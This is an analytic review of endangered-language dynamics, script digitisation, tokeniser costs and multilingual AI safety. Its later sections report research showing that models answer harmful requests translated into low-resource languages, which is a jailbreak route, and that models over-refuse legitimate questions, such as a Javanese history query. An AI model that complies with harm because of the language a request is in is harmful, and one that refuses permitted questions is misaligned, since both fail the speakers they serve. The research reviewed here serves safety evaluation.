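The model includes no bilingual people, although most speakers of small languages are bilingual. Galicia, in northwest Spain, fits the model poorly. Galician had lower status than Spanish throughout the period that Mira and Paredes (2005) studied in *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics*, yet most people there ended up speaking both languages, with minorities speaking only Galician or only Spanish.

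Mira and Paredes added a bilingual group and a parameter, k, for the similarity of the two languages. It runs from 0, when speakers of one can't converse with speakers of the other, to 1, when the two are the same language. Of the people who take up a second language, a fraction k keep their first and the rest abandon it. Some combinations of a, s and k allow both languages to survive indefinitely. Seoane and Mira fitted this version to a 2008 survey of Galicia and got a similarity of 0.71, which is compatible with lasting coexistence. The forecast is rough because they inferred the change over time from differences between age groups and relied on people's own reports of which language they used.

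In another model with bilinguals, by Minett and Wang, one language always dies. Seoane and Mira explain that only monolinguals attract people to a language in this model, whereas bilinguals attract them just as strongly in the model by Mira and his colleagues. Heinsalu, Patriarca and Léonard then tested levels of bilingual influence between these two. Both languages survived if bilinguals attracted others strongly enough and few people gave up being bilingual.

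Whether both languages survive also depends on the pattern of contacts between people. In simulated networks where everyone is a few steps from everyone else, bilinguals can speed up a language's extinction, but in networks of fairly isolated clusters, both languages can last. *Learning thresholds lead to stable language coexistence* (Tamm, Heinsalu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Abrams-Strogatz equation but adds the effects of memory and learning, which act as thresholds on each language's share of speakers. This change also permits coexistence. The prediction that one language is certain to die therefore depends on particular assumptions about how people learn and whom they copy.

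The internet probably makes Heinsalu's first condition harder to meet. A Galician speaker who posts only in Spanish looks to strangers like any other Spanish speaker, so does little to draw anyone towards Galician. Switching languages is also easier online than in the models, because someone who knows both can change from one message to the next.

### Getting a script onto a computer

People can speak a language without any equipment, but to write it on their phones they need software that handles its script. Adlam is an alphabet that two teenage brothers in Guinea, Ibrahima and Abdoulaye Barry, invented in the 1980s for Fulani, a language spoken across West Africa. For years they copied every book by hand. Endangered Alphabets, a project on minority scripts, reports that a mistake meant starting the page again.

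Computers store each letter as a number assigned by the Unicode standard, and Adlam's letters had not been assigned any. Microsoft's *Ibrahima & Abdoulaye Barry* (2019) describes how the brothers saved for nearly a year to hire a Seattle company, which made a font that drew Adlam shapes in place of Arabic letters. The computer still stored the text as Arabic, so anyone without the font would have seen a meaningless string of Arabic letters, and a web crawler would have collected the same string.

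The Unicode Consortium added Adlam to its standard in 2016. Google had a font and an Android keyboard by 2018, and Windows supported the script from May 2019, according to Microsoft's *ADLaM can an alphabet save a culture*. The brothers revised the letter shapes in 2019 because readers were confusing some of them, and a document from the Unicode Consortium (2024) lists further changes since then, each of which font makers have to follow. Adlam's users waited about three decades for ordinary digital text, and almost nothing they wrote before 2016 is on the web in a form that a language model could learn from.

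Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, examined 158 scripts still in use and found that 44 were not in Unicode. Another nine, including Adlam, were in Unicode but absent from the vocabularies of all four tokenisers Fukui tested. (A tokeniser is the program that cuts text into the pieces a language model reads.) Fukui says that 40 million people use Adlam, but that appears to be the total number of Fulani speakers, not just those who write in Adlam.

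### Finding the text on the web

The people who build a training set have to work out what language each web page is in. A language-identification program can only identify a language it has a label for, even if the text is in an easily recognized script such as Adlam, whose letters have their own range of Unicode numbers. CLD2, the program that Common Crawl uses, has no label for most languages.

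Languages that share the Latin alphabet with hundreds of others are much harder to find because they are rare. An error rate too low to matter for an English corpus can ruin a corpus for one of these languages. Suppose a crawl of two billion pages contains 2,000 in a small language, and a language identification program recognises all 2,000 but mislabels one in every 100,000 of the other pages. The program will collect about 20,000 wrong pages along with the 2,000 right ones, so 91% of the resulting corpus will be in other languages. Even if it mislabelled only one page in a million, half the corpus would be wrong.

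In *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had people check samples from 205 single-language collections in five public datasets. They found the worst problems in low-resource languages. At least 15 collections contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half the sentences were acceptable.

Builders of training sets also use filters to remove junk, and a filter designed for English can remove good writing in another language. DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model dropped any page whose words averaged more than ten characters. Greenlandic often expresses a whole English sentence in one long word, so this rule would discard a great deal of ordinary Greenlandic prose. Some datasets, such as FineWeb-2, address this by setting separate thresholds for each language. But choosing a sensible threshold requires a sample of good text in the language, which is hardest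 to find for the languages with the least text.

Each stage removes some of an already small supply of text. If a language has 2,000 genuine pages, and the program finds half of them and the filters keep half of those, a model will learn from 500. English loses pages at these stages too, but so many remain that the loss hardly affects how well a model learns English.

### Cutting text into pieces

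The surviving text then goes through the tokeniser. Most tokenisers begin with bytes, the eight-bit units in which computers store text. *MYTE* (2024) explains that UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode, gives basic Latin letters one byte each, Cyrillic letters two, and the letters of many South Asian scripts three or four. Unicode added Adlam late and gave its letters high numbers, so each takes four bytes. "Pular", the name of Guinea's variety of Fulani, takes five bytes in Latin letters and 20 in Adlam.

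Byte counts matter mostly because tokenisers don't treat all text alike. To build a tokeniser's vocabulary, a program repeatedly finds the most common pair of neighbouring units in a large sample of text and joins them into a new unit, called a token, until the vocabulary has perhaps 200,000 entries. Common English words become single tokens early on. A script that hardly appears in the sample gets few joins or none, so the tokeniser leaves its letters as separate bytes.

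Fukui found that Adlam takes 20.9 times as many tokens per character as English, averaged over the four tokenisers. Splitting Adlam into bytes would produce roughly this ratio, since each letter would take four tokens, while English averages about one token for every four or five letters. Fukui presents the ratio as the extra tokens needed to say the same thing, which isn't quite right, because Fulani and English may need different numbers of letters.

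The number of tokens matters because companies charge for commercial models by the token and a model can process only a limited number at a time. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, ran the same professionally translated sentences through 11 tokenisers. The table shows the number of tokens per word, compared with English, for four of them.

| Language and script | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 |
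|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa, Latin | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Yoruba, Latin | 2.55 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Amharic, Ethiopic | 9.68 | 7.36 | 3.05 | 2.47 |
| Bambara, N'Ko | 8.82 | 8.92 | 8.86 | 8.73 |

Somide treats these ratios as differences in price for the same meaning, but they compare tokens per word, and translations vary in word count. Amharic generally needs fewer words than English, so its true extra cost is lower than the table suggests. Comparing scripts within one language is more reliable. On GPT-5's tokeniser, Bambara takes 1.98 times as many tokens per word as English in Latin letters and 8.92 times as many in N'Ko, a script invented for Bambara and related languages. Switching from Latin letters to N'Ko therefore makes the same text about 4.5 times as expensive. It also reduces how much text fits in the model's context window. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about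 105,000 words of English but fewer than 12,000 words of Bambara in N'Ko.

Languages written in the Latin alphabet can also be expensive to process. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Yoruba was the most expensive of the tested languages on GPT-4o, ahead of Bengali, Hindi, Tamil and Arabic. Yoruba marks tones and some vowels with accents, which may cause the tokenizer to split its words into more tokens.

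Developers can reduce the number of tokens a language needs. Amharic's figure fell from 7.36 on GPT-5's tokeniser to 2.47 on that of Google's Gemma 4. Bengali needs 1.56 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o, compared with about 4.5 times as many on two open models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Amharic and Bengali have enough text online for a developer who wants to include them, but N'Ko has very little and has gained nothing from any of the newer vocabularies. Developers' choices and the scarcity of text both seem to matter, and the choices seem to matter most for languages with a moderate amount of text.

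The amount of text online closely tracks these costs. Across 45 scripts, Fukui found that the number of speakers accounted for 43% of the variation in token cost (on logarithmic scales), and that adding the amount of web text raised this to 79%. Although the correlation alone doesn't show which causes which, there is little doubt that the amount of text affects token cost, at least at first, because developers build the vocabulary from that text.

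A tokeniser's poor vocabulary can also outlast the conditions that produced it. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) found that GPT-5 uses the same tokeniser as GPT-4o, and that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash splits ordinary text exactly as DeepSeek-V3 did. Even if Adlam users had doubled the amount of Adlam text on the web between those releases, the newer models would have split it into bytes.

### Do weak tools reduce use?

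A shortage of text leads to poor tools, but this becomes a feedback loop only if poor tools in turn leave the language with less text. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) describes two ways this could happen with Hakka, a Chinese language with a declining number of speakers in Taiwan. In the use loop, people find that a chatbot or translator works badly in Hakka and switch to Mandarin or English, so they write less Hakka and there is less text for training the next generation of tools. The other loop involves machine-written text.

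The Abrams-Strogatz equation can represent the use loop with one change. Let x be the small language's share of everything a bilingual community writes online. The lack of bilinguals in the model then matters less, since most messages are in one language or the other even when their writers know both. Abrams and Strogatz kept status constant, but here it would rise and fall with use, because heavier use leads to better tools. Suppose the ratio s/(1 − s) equals r · (x/(1 − x))^b, where r is the ratio when the two languages have equal use and b is the strength of the effect of use on tools. The point at which the flows balance becomes

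(x/(1 − x))^(a − 1 + b) = 1/r.

This has the same effect as adding b to the volatility. Two languages that could coexist with a at 0.9 would have a tipping point again if b were 0.2. A fairly weak link between use and tools could therefore make a stable situation unstable. But b is hypothetical, and it would be zero if people wrote in their language regardless of how well the software worked.

The first two of Chang's eight testable propositions are about the use loop. The first is that languages and dialects with less data will have larger gaps in performance. Comparisons between languages provide good evidence for this. For example, Burkert and colleagues found a strong correlation between web share and translation quality. There is less evidence for dialects within one language, where a good average score for Hakka could hide poor results for some of its varieties.

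The second proposition is that people who can and want to use a minority language will switch away from it more often if AI tools perform worse in it. Chang has no data on this and presents it as a mechanism to investigate, not as a finding about Hakka. To test it, researchers would have to control for each person's fluency, earlier preferences and task. They would also have to exclude switching by bilinguals who simply like to mix languages, and follow users long enough to see whether any change lasted after the tool was no longer new.

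If Hakka continues to decline while AI tools for it remain poor, that alone wouldn't show that the poor tools are causing the decline. Chang cites surveys from 2004, 2011 and 2016 that connect the loss of Hakka to television, migration out of Hakka districts and marriage to non-Hakka speakers, all of which were affecting the language before chatbots existed. These older causes could explain the continued decline, and the poor tools could be another result of it.

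There are also signs that people will put up with bad tools. Adlam spread for decades through handwritten books, and people in Greenland, including teenagers, text in Greenlandic although little software supports it. In both cases, people have had strong reasons to write. Speakers who are less attached to their language, or who need a tool for work, may behave differently. The loop depends on weak tools leading people to use their language less, which is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured this directly.

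### When machines write the next training set

The second loop doesn't require speakers to change their behaviour. Someone uses a machine translator to fill a website with text in a small language. A crawler collects the pages, and developers train the next model on them, errors included. Such pages can make up much of the text available in a small language, whereas in a large one they are mixed with billions of human-written pages.

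The Greenlandic Wikipedia went through at least the first part of this. On 12 September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close it. The committee explained, in a statement reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, that Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. People had added machine-made text, first from experimental Greenlandic translators and later from tools such as Google Translate, and much of it was nonsense. A single administrator with academic training in Greenlandic had been deleting it. The committee concluded that the site could do harm by misrepresenting the language.

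Jacob Judah, who reported on the case for *MIT Technology Review* that month, found similar problems elsewhere. Volunteers who edit four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. Judah worried about a cycle in which translation systems learn from bad Wikipedia articles and produce bad translations, which people then paste into new articles.

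The problem extends beyond Wikipedia. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues searched the web for sentences that appear in several languages. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations tended to be, which suggests that machines had produced them. Such text made up a large fraction of all the web content they found in lower-resource languages. Much of it seemed to be translated from poor English content of the sort people publish to earn advertising money. A language's share of Common Crawl can therefore grow even when no more people are writing in it.

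Better translators may weaken this loop. Training on accurate machine text could help a model in a language with almost nothing else, and developers often create synthetic text for that reason. The harm is greatest when the translator is bad and nobody checks the output, as happened in Greenlandic. But accurate text can still lack variety. Chang cites Sourati and colleagues (2026), who examined over 880,000 texts and found that rewriting by language models kept the main content but made the writing less varied. Chang's third proposition is that minority languages will lose dialect words and cultural expressions in the same way. Sourati and colleagues didn't study Hakka, and Chang doesn't claim that anyone has observed the effect there.

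According to the fourth proposition, which covers the full cycle, later text collections will contain less of a language's variety as people write less and reuse more machine text, unless new human writing or a deliberate policy interrupts the process. The best evidence is an experiment by Guo and colleagues (2024), in which models trained repeatedly on synthetic text lost diversity in vocabulary, grammar and meaning. This establishes a loop within training, but Chang still considers it an open question whether communities then change how they speak and write. The note under the paper's diagram describes its arrows as "proposed relationships, not empirically established causal effects".

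The other four propositions concern ways to break this cycle. Chang expects systems built on more varied and better-documented material to preserve more of a language's dialects, and communities with real power over testing and correction to find more of the errors that matter. Chang also expects such systems to increase the use of the language, as far as people's skills and institutions allow. The last proposition predicts that if two services are used equally, speakers will judge the one that preserves alternative forms to be more faithful. These propositions are also untested, and Chang warns that no tool can replace parents passing a language on to their children.

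The committee interrupted the synthetic-text loop in Greenlandic by closing the Greenlandic Wikipedia and moving any remaining content to the Wikimedia Incubator. This removed a source of bad training text but left an official language without a full Wikipedia. Kornai would have counted that as a sign that the language was failing to ascend digitally, although Greenlanders of all ages still speak and text in it every day.

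## Three explanations of weak safety coverage

Chang's loops concern how well AI tools work in a language, not whether they refuse harmful requests in it. There are three explanations for weak refusal. One extends the loop to safety training. Under another, refusal should extend to any language that a model understands. Under the third, the gap results from decisions by governments, funders and a few AI companies.

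### Safety as one more missing tool

Simons and colleagues found that digital tools reach languages in a fairly regular order, with spellcheckers early and virtual assistants near the end. Safety training would presumably come later still, since a company has little reason to teach an assistant to refuse harmful requests in Khmer before the assistant is useful in Khmer. A language whose digital support stalls partway would then lack safety training for the same reasons it lacks a virtual assistant.

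Nobody seems to have argued the whole case in print, from Kornai's digitally dead languages to safety training. Neither Kornai nor Simons and colleagues wrote about safety, so placing it at the end of the sequence is an extrapolation from their work. Other authors have argued for individual links in the sequence.

Khanna and Li argue for the link between tools and text, much as Chang does with the use loop. They add that the languages they call Strongholds, which do well both offline and online, attract platform investment, research funding and commercial products. They cite Kornai, but they write about how well models perform and don't extend the argument to safety training. They also acknowledge that they have no data over time, so they can't tell whether the gaps are widening.

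Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) come closest to describing a complete safety loop, in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper that doesn't draw on Kornai. Their "dual curse" is that a model answers more harmful requests in a low-resource language and also refuses more harmless ones. They give the example of a student who asks in Javanese about the mass killings of 1965–66 in Indonesia and gets a refusal, when the same question in English gets a proper answer. They argue that such refusals push people into other languages and so reduce the amount of text in their own. The paper's reasoning is more useful than its figures, since it cites a 2024 study for a claim about GPT-5, which did not exist then.

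The argument depends on over-refusal, because a willingness to answer harmful requests would not by itself drive many people away from a language. Someone who wants help with a harmful task has no reason to stop writing Javanese when the model agrees to help. Ordinary users might switch languages if a model gave them dangerous advice or kept refusing reasonable questions. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) raises the further possibility that safety training makes a model less useful for ordinary tasks, and by different amounts in different languages. If the loss is greater in small languages, safety training could itself lead some of their speakers to switch.

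Funding decisions could also sustain the loop, even if no speaker changes language. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a "reinforcing cycle" in which limited pre-training leaves a model with a poor grasp of a language, so safety methods achieve little, and poor benchmarks hide the failure. Their review lists three safety benchmarks for African languages, compared with eight for particular countries and regions of Asia. But no step in their description leads back to pre-training, so it is not yet a cycle. Underinvestment could be the missing step, because managers have no reason to spend money on a failure that no test detects. Lucas and colleagues argue that teams "will rationally underinvest in the long tail" of small languages unless their company treats multilingual safety as a core requirement.

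Such failures can stay hidden even in languages that a developer has officially tested. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that claims of wide language coverage "routinely dissolve on inspection" of a single language's portion. If a developer reports that it evaluated a model in many languages, including Hausa, readers will reasonably assume that the Hausa test was about as rigorous as the English one. Academic research doesn't make up for this. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and, according to Lemofouet and colleagues, found a persistent and growing gap between English and other languages.

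### The pre-training bottleneck

A stronger version of the loop argument holds that money for safety training would not help much even if it were available. *The Language Barrier* (2024) translated a standard set of human preference judgements into several languages and trained a model on the translations. Training in high-resource languages lowered the rate of harmful replies, but training in low-resource languages brought "little to no improvement".

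Lucas and colleagues attribute this result to the reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. They report that reward models pick the better of two answers only 49–50% of the time in low-resource languages. This is no better than chance, so the reward model encourages harmful answers about as often as safe ones, and further training on its scores doesn't help. According to them, the model saw too little of the language in pre-training to score answers accurately. If they are right, models need more pre-training text in a language before safety training in that language can work.

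They also name results that would prove them wrong. One is a reward model trained only on high-resource languages that scores just as accurately in low-resource ones. Another is a better tokeniser that closes the accuracy gap without any other change.

Lucas and colleagues' own experiment is weaker evidence of a bottleneck than they suggest. They tested guard models on harmful content in 50 English dialects, reasoning that dialects share most of their pre-training text and don't need translating. Without extra training, the models averaged 82.8% accuracy in standard American English and 67.1% across the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples cut the overall gap to 0.2 percentage points or less, although in six dialects a disparity of about six points remained in how often the models missed harmful content. Lucas and colleagues attribute this remaining disparity to a bottleneck. But a small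 amount of targeted training removed nearly all of the average gap, as we would expect if developers' decisions were to blame. We also can't infer much about Dzongkha from this result, since even an unusual English dialect shares most of its words with standard English.

A loop can be real and still be too weak to matter. Suppose that losing one unit of safety coverage leads, through lost text and lost investment, to a further loss of *f* units in the next generation of models. The total loss is then

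1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1/(1 − f).

Suppose each unit of lost safety coverage causes *f* units of further loss. If *f* is 0.2, the total loss ends up 25% larger than the original loss. If *f* is 0.8, it ends up five times as large. If *f* is 1 or more, the losses continue until no coverage is left. Only this last case is comparable to language death, and nobody has estimated *f*.

### Learning what harm is once

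The case for transfer begins with evidence that models use some of the same internal features across languages. In 2025 Anthropic asked its model Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages and traced the model's internal activity. The same features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time, before the model put the answer into the language of the question. The share of features common to different languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

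This experiment did not test refusal, but it is natural to extend its result to refusal. If "poison" and "intent to hurt someone" are also shared concepts, then a model that has learned to refuse requests involving them in English has also learned something about refusing them in Khmer. Developers would not need Khmer annotators. Safety coverage would widen as models came to understand more languages, which is already happening for commercial reasons.

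The concepts that models share across languages seem to come from how these models learn, not from the amount of English on the web. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different proportions of English and found that shared representations formed even when no language dominated. This suggests that the shared concepts aren't really English ones that a model reaches by translating internally.

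*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) provides some direct evidence about safety too. It found that English training against toxic text also reduced toxicity in other languages. How well the model matched sentences with their translations in a given language predicted how well the training carried over to it. This suggests a more exact version of the transfer position, in which safety carries over to the extent that a model represents two languages alike. But the experiment covered only high- and mid-resource languages, because the toxicity-scoring tool didn't support any others.

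Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for transfer in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. Earlier work had found that refusal in English depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal activations. In tests across 14 languages, Wang and colleagues found evidence that the English direction also works in other languages, and that a direction found in any language the model handles safely works in all the others. They concluded that the mechanisms of refusal "seem fundamentally language-independent".

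The main difficulty is that, in their own results, models separated harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly outside English and mostly failed to refuse in Yoruba, the only language in the set with very little text. Ivanova repeated the work with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and found that universality is a matter of degree and fails in the languages where a model's refusals are weakest. So a model may have one shared refusal mechanism that requests in Yoruba often fail to trigger.

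Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Bridges Safety?* that a model may answer a factual question correctly in a language and then comply with a harmful request in the same language, so poor comprehension can't fully explain weak safety coverage. They call this a failure of routing, meaning that the model understands the request but doesn't connect it with refusal. This is somewhat encouraging, because adding a missing connection should be easier than teaching a missing language. But a model could keep improving at Swahili without ever making the connection, so there is less reason to hope that the safety gap will close by itself.

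Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, describe English as a hub and other languages as spokes. They trace refusal in the spokes to a set of shared neurons that make up under 0.3% of the model, and they expect improvements to the hub to "automatically propagate" to the spokes. To strengthen the connection, they used 802 English requests with safe replies, translated into the other languages. The study is limited as evidence about small languages because its "non-high-resource" group includes Chinese and Korean, and because the model received training examples in other languages, so the improvement was not spontaneous. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) comes closer to pure transfer, improving safety across ten languages, only four of which were in the training set, without using any model replies in the target languages.

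Other researchers doubt that models have a universal representation of harm that can transfer between languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) rejected that idea for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Much like Miao and colleagues, it found that the models had the concepts but did not connect them to refusal, so the two groups largely agree on the mechanism and disagree mostly about what to call it. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) takes a middle position. English-only refusal training did not make its models safe in other languages, but safety transferred better between related languages such as Polish and Czech. A small language might therefore be safer than its own text would suggest if it has a large relative, but would have little to draw on otherwise.

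Lucas and colleagues argue against expecting larger models to solve the problem. If most safety tests are in English, researchers will mostly detect improvement in English and overestimate how far it has spread. They also argue that scaling amplifies whatever is already plentiful. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, reports such a "Matthew Effect", in which high-resource languages gained more safety from scaling than other languages did. Neither point rules out transfer, since a gap can widen for a while even as every language improves.

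### Scarcity as a decision

Khanna and Li accept that there is a loop but trace its origin to politics. Even small European languages, they argue, have more online presence than their speaker numbers would predict, while languages across much of Africa have less. They attribute this to colonial governments that ranked languages, and to the Western institutions that later built keyboards, spellcheckers and search engines mainly for their own languages. In their view, today's technical standards continue the pattern because people in English-speaking settings defined what counts as a "quality" web page or a "notable" Wikipedia topic.

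The chart can't separate colonial history from national wealth, literacy or the language of schooling, though colonial rule shaped all three. A shortage that people created may still be slow and expensive to undo, so knowing its history doesn't tell us what a company could do about it next year.

This argument has led several authors to object to the term "low-resource". Khanna and Li cite Adebara and Abdul-Mageed (2022), who argue that many African languages lack data because Western institutions did not invest in them, rather than because of any deficiency in the languages. Khanna and Li prefer "systematically under-resourced", which draws attention to the people responsible.

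*Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) argues more bluntly that researchers have never defined "low-resourced" and apply it to almost anything that isn't English, including languages with millions of speakers. It says that resources for those languages are "always out there", and that researchers who lack a dataset should make one instead of using the label as an excuse. It also argues that applying the same label to endangered languages hides how much worse off they are.

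*Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) sorts out the grammar of the different labels:

| Term | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Low resource | A permanent property of the language itself |
| Low-resourced | A state that the language is in and may leave |
| Under-resourced | The same kind of state, judged against some benchmark |
| Resource-scarce | Not enough to meet somebody's demand |

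Under the last term, oddly, a language nobody wants to process isn't scarce in anything. The paper settles on "low-resourced" as the neutral choice. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* examined how papers use these words and found that they refer to four different things: social and political constraints, human and digital resources, existing artefacts such as data and descriptions of the language, and the community's say in what gets built.

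The choice of word affects how the safety gap is explained. A study that finds more harmful answers in low-resource languages appears to have found the cause if scarcity is a property of a language such as Hausa, but it has only shown where the problem occurs if institutions produced the scarcity. Still, a model trained on 2,000 pages of Dzongkha will be poor at Dzongkha whoever is to blame, so the critics have a better argument about causes and remedies than about how refusal fails.

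The decision position can connect a language's history to its safety coverage only if developers have the means to extend safety training. Lucas and colleagues offer evidence that they do, noting that a safety dataset can be orders of magnitude smaller than general pre-training data. They also point to safety context distillation, in which developers have a model answer harmful requests with safety instructions in the prompt, then train a model to give the same answers without the instructions. This cut harmful replies by 78–89% in Aya, a multilingual model from the company Cohere. Lucas and colleagues present the method as a change to pre-training, but Aya's developers applied it while fine-tuning an already pre-trained model. The result therefore counts against the bottleneck Lucas and colleagues describe and supports the view that developers can act now. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026)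 has a similar aim and uses templates to produce multilingual safety training at scale.

Leading developers also know about the problem. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an issue brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking risks. The brief acknowledges emerging evidence that safety can degrade outside English, but calls the cause unclear because the fault could lie in the model, in the classifiers around it, or in both. Companies that have not yet located the fault may be neglecting these languages, or they may face a harder problem than the critics suppose.

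People who hold this position tend to favour public policy solutions. Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, tested five models in the 24 official languages of the European Union and proposed mandatory assessments of multilingual capabilities and vulnerabilities, along with state support for development. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) recommends that governments include language inclusion in their national AI policies and that universities build evaluation datasets. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) treats the problem as one of "fairness and participation", because failed safeguards mostly harm already marginalised communities that had no part in designing them.

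### Where the predictions differ

Most authors combine these positions. Khanna and Li think that institutions created the shortage and a loop maintains it. Lucas and colleagues point to a bottleneck, poor incentives and the influence of colonial history. Different explanations may also hold for different languages. Transfer might be enough for Indonesian, a developer's decision might determine coverage for Amharic, and a loop might operate among languages with almost no text.

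Locally specific harms are a particular problem for transfer. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study by Inuwa-Dutse (2025) in which gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, recommended toxic local products to Hausa speakers as safe. A general rule against poisoning people may well have transferred from English, but it doesn't help if the model can't identify the product. Lucas and colleagues separate global harms, such as instructions for making weapons, from local ones, such as caste-based slurs, and want affected communities to define the local ones. Someone who expects safety training to transfer could agree and still expect training in English to cover the global harms in other languages.

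The positions also differ over money and timing. If transfer is closing the gap anyway, a new law would make little difference. If developers' decisions are responsible, a law should work quickly, but mainly in the languages it names. If a loop is responsible, it would undo a brief effort unless the effort was large enough to leave the language with more writers and more text than before. Most of the entries below are inferences from the arguments, not forecasts that the authors have made.

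| | Loop | Transfer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap by digital status | Grows steadily from thriving to still languages, until models no longer understand the requests | Depends on how well the model understands the language, and is smaller for relatives of large languages | Jumps between languages that developers cover and those they don't, even when both have similar amounts of text |
| Gap across model generations | Persists or widens | Shrinks without any targeted work | Shrinks when a developer adds a language, and otherwise changes little |
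| A few training examples | Little effect where pre-training text is thin | Large effect, which spreads to languages outside the training set | Enough effect to make coverage affordable, with or without spread |
| Locally specific harms | Go unnoticed, because nobody has built a test for them | Remain after general refusal has improved | Improve where developers pay local speakers to define and test them |
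| A policy change | Fades unless it also increases use and text | Makes little difference | Works quickly in the languages that the policy names |

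## Whether refusal falls with a language's digital status

If a feedback loop keeps safety training away from small languages, models should refuse harmful requests less often as a language's digital status falls. Researchers have measured refusal across languages since 2023, and most found less of it outside English. But they rank languages by the amount of web text rather than by Kornai's classes, so testing his account requires first sorting the languages they studied into his classes.

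### GPT-4 in 2023

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested GPT-4 on the same 520 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into 12 other languages. Human annotators labelled the replies as engaging with the request, refusing it, or unclear. The table gives percentages for nine of the languages.

| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
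| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Italian | 0.6 | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| Hindi | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| Ukrainian | 2.3 | 96.0 | 1.7 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |

Other papers usually quote a figure of 79% from this study, which counts a request as answered if GPT-4 answered it in at least one of the four low-resource languages at the bottom of the table. The average for a single language was 35%. Four independent attempts, one in each language, would have produced a combined figure of 84%, roughly the same as the 79% observed. The combined figure is relevant to a determined attacker, who can try all four languages, but it greatly overstates how often GPT-4 would have answered an ordinary Zulu speaker.

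Yong and colleagues explained the result as mismatched generalisation, a term from earlier work on why safety training fails. A model picks up abilities from all of its pre-training data, but its safety training covers much less. This leaves areas where the model can help but hasn't learned to refuse. Zulu fits this description well, but Hmong fits less well because GPT-4 usually didn't answer the Hmong requests, even though it refused only 4.6% of them. Often it just named the language or translated the request into English.

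Even in 2023 the worst results didn't always come from the smallest languages. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four widely used models and found all of them much less safe outside English, with the worst results in Bengali, Hindi and Japanese. The paper describes these three languages as very low-resource in pre-training data, which is hard to accept for Japanese, since Joshi and colleagues put it in their top class and Kornai used it as an example of a thriving language.

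### Open models, tier by tier

The clearest evidence of a link between refusal and web text comes from Aziz and colleagues, who tested three open models on 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages.

| Model | Refused, high-resource | Refused, low-resource |
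|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |

Refusal falls by nine points from the first tier to the second and by 35 from the second to the third, so the decline looks more sudden than steady. The choice of model matters about as much as the tier. In the low-resource languages, Gemma refused more than twice as often as the other two models.

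Within the lowest tier, a high refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, its highest rate among the six low-resource languages, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones. In Amharic it refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones. The gap between the two rates was widest in Sinhala, Khmer and Burmese, where it averaged 25 percentage points.

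Ivanova tested fewer languages on a larger Qwen model and found a clearer pattern. The table adds each language's class in Joshi and colleagues' scheme, where 5 is the best resourced.

| Language | Class | First-language speakers | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 380 million | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 3 | 5.1 million | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 47 million | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 1 | 1.1 million | 87.9% |
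| Tajik | 1 | 8.4 million | 92.0% |

The model complies with harmful requests more often at each step down in digital status, and its compliance has no clear relation to the number of speakers. With only five languages and one model, the order could be partly due to chance. Belarusian may also have done well because it closely resembles Russian, rather than because of how much Belarusian text is available.

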